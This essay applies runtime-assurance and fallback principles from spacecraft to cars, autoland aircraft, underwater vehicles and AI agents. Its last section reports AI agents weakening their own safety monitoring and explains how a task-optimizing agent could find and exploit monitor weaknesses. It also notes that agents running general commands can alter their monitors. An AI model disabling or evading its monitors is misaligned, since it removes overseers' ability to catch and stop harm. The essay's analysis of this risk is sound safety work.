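A veto can still do harm. The lander would have to choose among worse sites if the network rejected mostly the good ones, and it could run out of propellant if the network rejected them all. It therefore needs a rule for ignoring vetoes below a certain altitude or propellant level. Limiting the network to vetoes also gives up some of its benefit, since the lander can't use a good site that only the network recognised.

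On a crewed lunar landing, an astronaut with a window and enough altitude can overrule the network's choice of landing site. For an uncrewed lander, or a crewed one in blowing dust, I would give the network full authority only at sites much like those where it had already done well on real landings. It can gain that experience in shadow mode, where it runs without control of the lander, because images of the ground taken during a descent are useful whichever system picks the site.

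### Triggering an abort

A launch abort leaves no time for a person to act, but the conventional trigger with fixed limits already works. A neural network might recognise a dangerous combination of pressures and vibrations before any single reading passed its limit. With two seconds of warning instead of one, Orion's crew would be about 200 metres from the explosion instead of 50.

The safest way to use the network is to let it trigger aborts but never block them. If it misses a failure, the conventional trigger protects the crew as well as it did before, so the new danger comes from false aborts. Running the network in shadow mode on ordinary successful launches can measure how often it would cause them. About 300 launches without a false alarm would support a false-abort rate below 1 in 100.

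If a false abort kills the crew once in 100 times, the added risk is at most about 1 in 10,000 per launch. If the rocket fails once in 200 launches and earlier warning saves the crew in a tenth of those failures, the warning saves a crew once in 2,000 launches, which is five times the added risk. A rocket that flies every few days could launch 300 times within a few years, but the SLS could not. For a rarely flown rocket, engineers could use the network on the ground to find which combinations of readings precede a failure, then write the most useful ones into a fixed rule that they can check.

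### Medical advice for a Mars crew

A crew near Mars may wait 40 minutes for a doctor on Earth to answer. NASA and Google have built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which Google Cloud describes as a proof of concept for helping astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms. MeriTalk's *NASA and Google Launch Space Doctor AI Assistant* reports that the assistant is meant to support a crew medical officer or flight surgeon, so a person would still make the decision.

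*Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* raises the possibility that the crew member with medical training could be the patient. Someone with little training would then have to act on the AI assistant's advice. *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (2025) warns that people without medical training may not spot a model's errors, such as incomplete advice about a suspected appendicitis. In practice, the assistant would hold much of the authority even though a crew member gave the treatment.

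Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, tested a NASA assistant with a type of medical school exam that uses simulated cases. The assistant used the language model Llama 3.1, and a volunteer played the crew medical officer. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, gave it exam marks of 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury, which don't measure the share of patients it would diagnose correctly. According to the abstract, it did better on diagnosis than on treatment and had trouble with some complex cases.

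Three complaints are a very small sample, and even if all three answers were perfect, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. *Comprehensive Review of Nystagmus and Vertigo Diagnostics* cites a survey of AI tools for 119 conditions given priority in a NASA model for exploration missions. Nelson and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the prompt, the written instructions given to the AI model, so any change to it should require new tests.

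*NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology* (Le, 2026) still describes the assistant as a proof of concept, but reports that AI guidance combined with a portable ultrasound scanner provided real-time diagnostic help during a simulated mission. Computing power is another constraint. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and at two bytes per weight the largest needs 810 gigabytes of memory. In WTOP's *How AI is helping space exploration now*, the scientist Theiling says NASA is developing much lighter models because power in space is limited. Good results from a large model would not show that a smaller one was safe.

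Conventional software can block some bad advice, such as a dose above the maximum, a drug the patient is allergic to or one that is not in the medicine cabinet, but it cannot determine whether the diagnosis is right. For most illnesses the crew have time to send the assistant's advice to Earth and wait for a doctor to approve it before doing anything irreversible. Doctors could also collect evidence in shadow mode by treating real patients themselves and recording what the assistant would have advised.

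An emergency that could kill within minutes leaves no time for anyone to approve the assistant's decisions, and the realistic alternative to the assistant may be a frightened crewmate with a written checklist. A trial could compare the two by giving people with astronauts' medical training the same simulated emergencies, with half the people using the assistant and half using the checklist, and counting the harmful decisions in each group.

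## Applying these methods to other vehicles and to AI agents

Some other vehicles and AI agents also operate where nobody can take over in time. A robotaxi has no driver, a small aircraft's only pilot can fall ill, and an underwater vehicle spends most of its dive out of radio contact. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, can act faster than anyone can read. Runtime assurance could limit the harm from any of these if its five assumptions hold: the monitor can measure the hazard, engineers know the recoverable region, the fallback ends in a safe state, the monitor is independent and simple, and the controller cannot alter it.

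### Driverless cars

When a driverless car cannot safely continue its trip, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space, and these are not equally safe. Remote staff can advise a car that has stopped, but they are too slow to intervene in an emergency on a motorway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in the three seconds that staff might need to notice a problem and react.

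Engineers can calculate part of the recoverable region much as they do for a docking. In 2017 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a formula for the gap a car must keep from the one in front:

gap = *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *τ* its reaction delay, *a* its greatest possible acceleration during that delay and *b* the braking it can reliably achieve. The car in front has speed *w* and can brake no harder than *c*. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the delay is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 39 metres. If a wet road reduces *b* to 4 while the car in front still grips well, the gap doubles to about 79 metres.

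This covers only the car in front. A child could run out from behind any parked van, and a car that allowed for this everywhere would hardly move. Engineers must therefore assume that other people will behave in certain ways, and the guarantee fails when they don't. They need no such assumption when calculating how to dock with a station in a steady orbit.

A crash in San Francisco shows how the fallback itself can do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic, so the car moved off again and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, but this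 car needed to stay where it was, and the software could not select the right response without detecting the person underneath.

Stopping can also be safe for one car but not for a fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. According to Waymo, its cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The power cut was a common cause that overloaded the human backup for the whole fleet.

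In May 2026, the drafters of new United Nations rules for such cars replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The new phrase is more accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes an approach built on a safety case, and UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management and keep monitoring their cars in service. One of the resulting regulations is still pending, and countries have six months to object, a period that runs into 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

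A draft global regulation from January 2026 required automated driving systems to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A monitor cannot check this from moment to moment, but a fleet's record can test part of it. US roads have roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A large fleet can drive that far in a few years, but no space programme could make a comparable number of landings.

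### Aircraft that land themselves

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot cannot fly it. As with the F-16's Auto GCAS, the controller that may fail is a person. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three triggers. The system can detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and engage if the pilot doesn't respond. It can also engage if the pilot doesn't respond after an automatic emergency descent. Finally, a pilot or passenger can engage it by pressing a button.

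The system then broadcasts a mayday call and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It chooses an airport by weather, wind and runway length, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* says it keeps monitoring known terrain and weather until it lands. But according to the FAA, it does not avoid other aircraft, check whether the runway is closed, or detect people and equipment on the runway. It relies on controllers and other pilots to hear the broadcasts and clear the way.

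The first activation in service came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the system engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could use all of the system's functions or none. They chose to leave it on and monitor it, ready to take over.

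The system still broadcast "pilot incapacitation" because it can measure cabin pressure but can only infer the condition of the pilots. The mistake was on the safe side, since controllers gave the aircraft priority. But a false activation can also disrupt other flights. The airport closed, and a controller who did not know when it would reopen told another pilot to wait in the air. A runway is a good place to stop for the people on board, but stopping there could endanger an aircraft behind them that was short of fuel.

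The fallback also depends on GPS. If the signal fails, the aircraft flies straight and does not try to land until the signal returns, so in a long enough outage it would run out of fuel. An ordinary GPS fault is unlikely to coincide with a pilot's heart attack. Deliberate jamming over a wide area would be more worrying, because it could last for the rest of the flight.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland by October 2026, but only one emergency activation had been recorded. We can infer almost nothing from one success about how often an emergency landing would fail. The fleet's uneventful flights are better evidence that the system rarely takes over when it shouldn't.

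### Underwater vehicles

Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so an underwater vehicle on a long dive can communicate only by sound, if at all. Sound takes four seconds to travel 6,000 metres in water, and an acoustic link carries little data. The usual fallback is to stop the motors, drop a weight and float up. From 6,000 metres, at one metre per second, the ascent takes 100 minutes. At the surface, the vehicle can report its position by satellite and wait for a ship.

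In open water this resembles a spacecraft's safe mode. It needs little computing or power, and if the release mechanism works, it can succeed from almost any depth. At the surface, a ship may hit the vehicle, and a current of half a metre per second would carry it 43 kilometres in a day, but its operators usually have time to act.

The same fallback can strand a vehicle under ice. In February 2005, the British research vehicle Autosub2 failed to return from beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, about 17 kilometres from open water. An inquiry could not establish the cause, though an unwanted abort and a loss of power were both credible. Either would have left the buoyant vehicle pressed against the underside of the ice, where nobody could reach it.

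For a vehicle under ice, the recoverable region therefore depends on whether it can get back to open water. At 1.5 metres per second, a return of 17 kilometres takes just over three hours. The vehicle has to turn back while it has enough battery for that journey, and the fallback needs working motors and navigation as well as a weight. Using the open-water fallback unchanged would reliably strand the vehicle under the ice. Autosub2's successor completed six missions beneath another Antarctic glacier in 2009, but six successes alone would still allow a loss rate as high as 39% per mission.

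### Can a monitor measure the harm an AI agent might do?

An AI agent may write software, answer customers, buy supplies or manage other programs. Some of the possible harm is easy to measure, and there the methods for spacecraft carry over well. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $1,000. The agent can make five payments a minute of at most $20 each, and it takes up to two minutes for the monitor to read the account and block the card. The agent could spend another

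5 × $20 × 2 = $200

in that time, so the monitor has to block the card at $800. The $200 plays the same part as the distance a cargo ship travels before its brakes act.

The calculation also shows when monitoring cannot work. If the agent can start ten copies of itself, all using the same card, they could spend $2,000 in two minutes. No threshold would then keep spending within the $1,000 limit, and the company would have to restrict the number of copies or how fast they can pay.

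Other harms have no such number. A monitor can count the files an agent deletes and check the address on an email, but it can't easily tell whether the files mattered or the email is misleading. New code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw. Detecting these harms is more like finding boulders than limiting speed, because the monitor would need much of the ability that people wanted the agent for.

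A second language model used as the monitor can catch some errors, but the two models may make the same mistakes, as the comparison of wrong answers from different companies' models suggested. A language model is also far too complicated to verify as Simplex requires of a monitor. A short program that refuses every payment above $20 is much easier to trust, though it catches far fewer kinds of error.

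### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent has a recoverable region if a fallback can still repair whatever the agent might do before the next check. For example, if an agent edits documents and a separate system keeps every earlier version for 30 days, people can recover from any edit they notice within that time. They may be unable to recover if the agent can also delete the earlier versions.

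By contrast, once an agent sends confidential data to an outsider, no fallback can undo the disclosure. A monitor that reads a log and reacts to violations therefore cannot prevent this harm, even if it reacts within a second. The check has to happen before the message is sent, as it does in a safety filter.

Such a check will make mistakes. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a month, 10 of which would disclose something confidential, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 110 messages a month, about 100 of them harmless, and miss one disclosure every ten months on average. The filter also has to consider messages together, because several that are harmless individually may together disclose something confidential.

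An office has an advantage over a lander because it can often delay an action. The company can hold the 110 blocked messages until a person reads them, which takes perhaps an hour or two a month. It can also disconnect the agent from the outside world, much as engineers cut power to thrusters that must not fire. This makes the agent less useful, but it protects against disclosure without anyone having to define what is confidential.

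### Whether an agent can safely stop

An agent drafting a report can usually stop safely, because the draft can be finished later. Stopping is less safe for an agent moving money between two accounts. If it stops after taking $500 from the first and before adding it to the second, the money is missing from both.

Databases handle this problem with transactions. The software records both changes as a single unit and makes them permanent only when both are ready. If the program stops halfway, the database restores the original balances, so the system can recover wherever the agent stops. But this works only within systems that support transactions, and a database can't reverse a parcel delivery or a phone call.

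An agent that controls equipment may need a different fallback. If it manages the cooling of a data centre, switching it off could let the computers overheat, so a conventional controller has to take over. Agents also start other programs, which may keep running after the agent has stopped. To stop an agent reliably, an operator needs a list of everything it has started and a way to stop each item safely.

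### GURU: learned proposals and conventional decisions

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system that applies these ideas to engineering and operations. The team works at MSBAI, a company in Los Angeles. GURU divides authority as follows:

1. A language model translates a person's request into structured records that state quantities, units and limits. It makes no consequential decisions.
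2. Smaller trained models propose actions, predict their results and rank them.
3. A rules engine checks every consequential action against fixed limits before the action reaches a tool or a machine. Where several rules interact, it uses a solver that determines whether all the conditions can hold together.
4. Physics software that people have validated separately makes the final decision.

If an action breaks a rule, the engine can block it, lower its ranking, start a fallback or refer it to a person. The rules are "non-compensatory", so no predicted benefit can outweigh a violation.

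GURU's parts are at very different stages, which Grosvenor and colleagues set out openly:

| Use | What the team tested | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating airflow around aircraft | The whole process on 100 cases | Measuring how well it recovers from failed attempts |
| Warning of satellite collisions | Risk scores on recorded events; early screening stages | Completing the risk stage and building the final ranking |
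| Keeping aircraft away from falling debris | A replay of past traffic and constructed encounters | A validated system working from live data |
| Directing teams of uncrewed aircraft | Simulated missions | Making separation between aircraft a fixed limit |
| Controlling a small nuclear reactor | Physics models against published benchmarks; a simplified controller | The gate that would block unsafe commands |

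The airflow results are the strongest. An earlier version of the process produced a usable simulation in under 1% of cases. Switching to a different program for dividing the space around the aircraft into cells raised this to 39%, with the new program's settings chosen at random. Letting trained models choose the settings raised it to 74%. About half of the improvement therefore came from the trained models, and the rest came from better conventional software.

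A wrong proposal does little harm in this setting. In one case, a trained model predicted a 90% chance that a simulation would succeed, but the solver failed to reach a stable answer, which wasted some computer time. If the same arrangement were used on a reactor, the check would have to finish before the control mechanism moved and correctly predict what the reactor would do next.

The team also found that switching off the rules in an earlier version reduced the share of the aircraft's surface with a good enough simulation grid from 98% to 85%. The rules therefore improved the grid, but the test did not measure protection from harm.

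For satellite collisions, Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that their design "gives up nothing in accuracy". Its average F1 score was 0.628, against 0.622 for the best language model, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both scores are low by ECSS's rule of thumb, which would discard any network below 0.8, although the predicted miss distance comes from the physics calculations.

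The simulated aircraft teams had no fixed limit on how close they could fly to one another. Further training raised the share of successful missions from 56% to 70%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. The controller treated closeness as a penalty to weigh against others. For example, it would take a shortcut that saved 10 points even if passing close to another aircraft lost it 8. A fixed limit would rule out that shortcut however many points it saved. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose to close it.

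A program validated for one situation can also be wrong for another. In a constructed encounter, the team used DAIDALUS, NASA software validated for helping aircraft avoid one another in ordinary traffic, to avoid debris that slowed and drifted as it fell. The aircraft turned as DAIDALUS advised but still came too close to fragments at some moments. A planner that checked turns against the fragments' future paths avoided this, but the simulation had given it those exact paths.

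For the reactor, the design calls for about 100 slightly varied physics simulations of each proposed command before it can take effect. If the variations were random and no simulation broke a limit, the 3/*n* rule would support only a 3% bound on the chance of a violation. The proposed limits on temperature and reactivity, with proven error margins, would have to provide most of the confidence.

GURU's approach depends on a trustworthy component to make the decision. Physics solvers fill that role for airflow and orbits, but an agent that writes to customers has no equivalent. The rules engine could still enforce limits on recipients or refunds, but nothing would validate the advice in the message.

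### An agenda for systems that use foundation models

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a broader framework for cars, drones and robots. A foundation model, such as a language model or one that interprets both pictures and text, is a large network trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper is a research agenda that grew out of a seminar and draws on earlier experiments by others.

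Its central idea is to put an explicit description of the world between the network and the rest of the system. A network would turn a picture into a record such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left", rather than directly into a steering command. The record would include its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is valid. Conventional software can then apply rules to it. Each component also has a contract covering its inputs and outputs, as in the small-satellite design described earlier.

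Under Zheng and colleagues' proposal, designers would build the system around this description, testers would use it to generate realistic scenarios and look for gaps, and verification specialists would prove properties of the parts simple enough to analyse. A Simplex system would provide protection during operation. Testing would help set the thresholds for switching, but Zheng and colleagues treat those thresholds as evidence, not as guarantees.

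Foundation models would also help write specifications, tests and monitors, as long as an independent program checks the result. TARGET, an earlier system that the paper describes, uses a language model to translate traffic laws into a restricted format. Conventional software then checks the formatted rules and turns them into driving scenarios. Another system, SAFE, does something similar with accident reports. The same division of labour worked for the certified docking controllers, and this part of the agenda is the closest to practical use.

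It is harder to establish that the description matches the world. If the network omits a pedestrian, every later step can be logically correct and the car can still hit her. The Cruise crash was a failure of this kind, because the software responded properly to a side impact that had not happened. A monitor that reads the same description will make the same mistake. To address this, Zheng and colleagues propose interfaces that carry evidence about how the system obtained each fact, but they leave the theory for future research.

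They also hope that engineers could replace one model without repeating the whole approval, provided the new one meets the same contract. This would be valuable because developers often replace foundation models. But each new model would need its own failure-free trials, as a retrained network does.

The paper proposes starting with tasks whose results a program can check, then combining components into whole systems, and only later trying to verify foundation models directly. This order is sensible, but it means the agenda has least to offer in the near term for open-ended tasks, where people cannot yet define a correct result.

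### When an agent can reach its own monitor

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Such behavior violates the last of the five assumptions, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Spacecraft engineers plan for a network that overwrites the monitor's memory or uses too much computing time. They treat these as faults that occur regardless of what the monitor is about to do. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's attempts, harm occurs once in a million tasks. If the agent also disables the monitor before a tenth of its harmful actions, harm occurs about once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times as often, even though nothing is wrong with how the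 monitor is designed to detect harm.

Ordinary fault testing may not reveal this. If one command in a million exposes a weakness in the monitor, a docking network that issues one command a second might take about 12 days, running continuously, to find it by accident. An agent that tries different ways to finish a task, and keeps whatever works, could find it much sooner and then use it every time. The agent needs no hostile intention to do this, because training that rewards finished tasks can favour any method that removes obstacles, including a monitor that blocks the task.

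The two kinds of controller also differ in what they can change. InnoCube's network could output only three torques, so it could not alter its safety cage. The Simplex proof covers any sequence of commands from a controller restricted in this way. Many agents, however, write and run general computer commands, which engineers also use to install and configure monitors. The proof does not cover an agent using those commands to change its monitor.

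Some spacecraft practices still help with AI agents. An agent's monitor can run on a machine the agent has no permission to change, much like the separate safing computer on ESA's cargo ship. If the monitor stops responding, the system can stop the agent. For problems these practices don't address, engineers need methods from computer security, where designers assume that someone is searching for weaknesses. Those methods can fix known weaknesses, but they do not reliably estimate how many remain.

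The table compares the settings on all five assumptions.

| Setting | Can a monitor measure the hazard? | Do engineers know the recoverable region? | Does the fallback end somewhere safe? | Can the monitor be independent and simple? | Can engineers keep the controller from altering it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship docking | Yes, from distance and speed | Yes, if they know its braking strength | Yes, if it reaches a clear orbit | Yes, with its own rangefinder | Yes, with separate computers |
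| Driverless car | Often, but it may misclassify a crash | Only with assumptions about other people | Depends on where it stops | Partly, since it also has to recognise people | Yes, with separate computers |
| Aircraft with emergency autoland | Partly; it infers incapacity | Mostly, given fuel, GPS and a suitable runway | Yes for those on board, but it blocks the runway | Partly, since it depends on GPS | No; pilots can deliberately override it |
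| Underwater vehicle in open water | Mostly, from depth, leaks and battery charge | Yes, if it can drop its weight | Usually, at the surface | Yes | Yes |
| Underwater vehicle under ice | Partly; its position is uncertain | Only if they know its range and route | Only if it reaches open water | Partly, since the return needs navigation | Yes |
| AI agent in a closed workspace | Yes for spending and deletions, less so for quality | Yes, if they can reverse every change | Usually | Yes for permissions, not for meaning | Only if the monitor is outside its reach |
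| AI agent with outside access | Often not | Not after it sends data | Not always | Only for simple limits | Not reliably, if it can run general commands |
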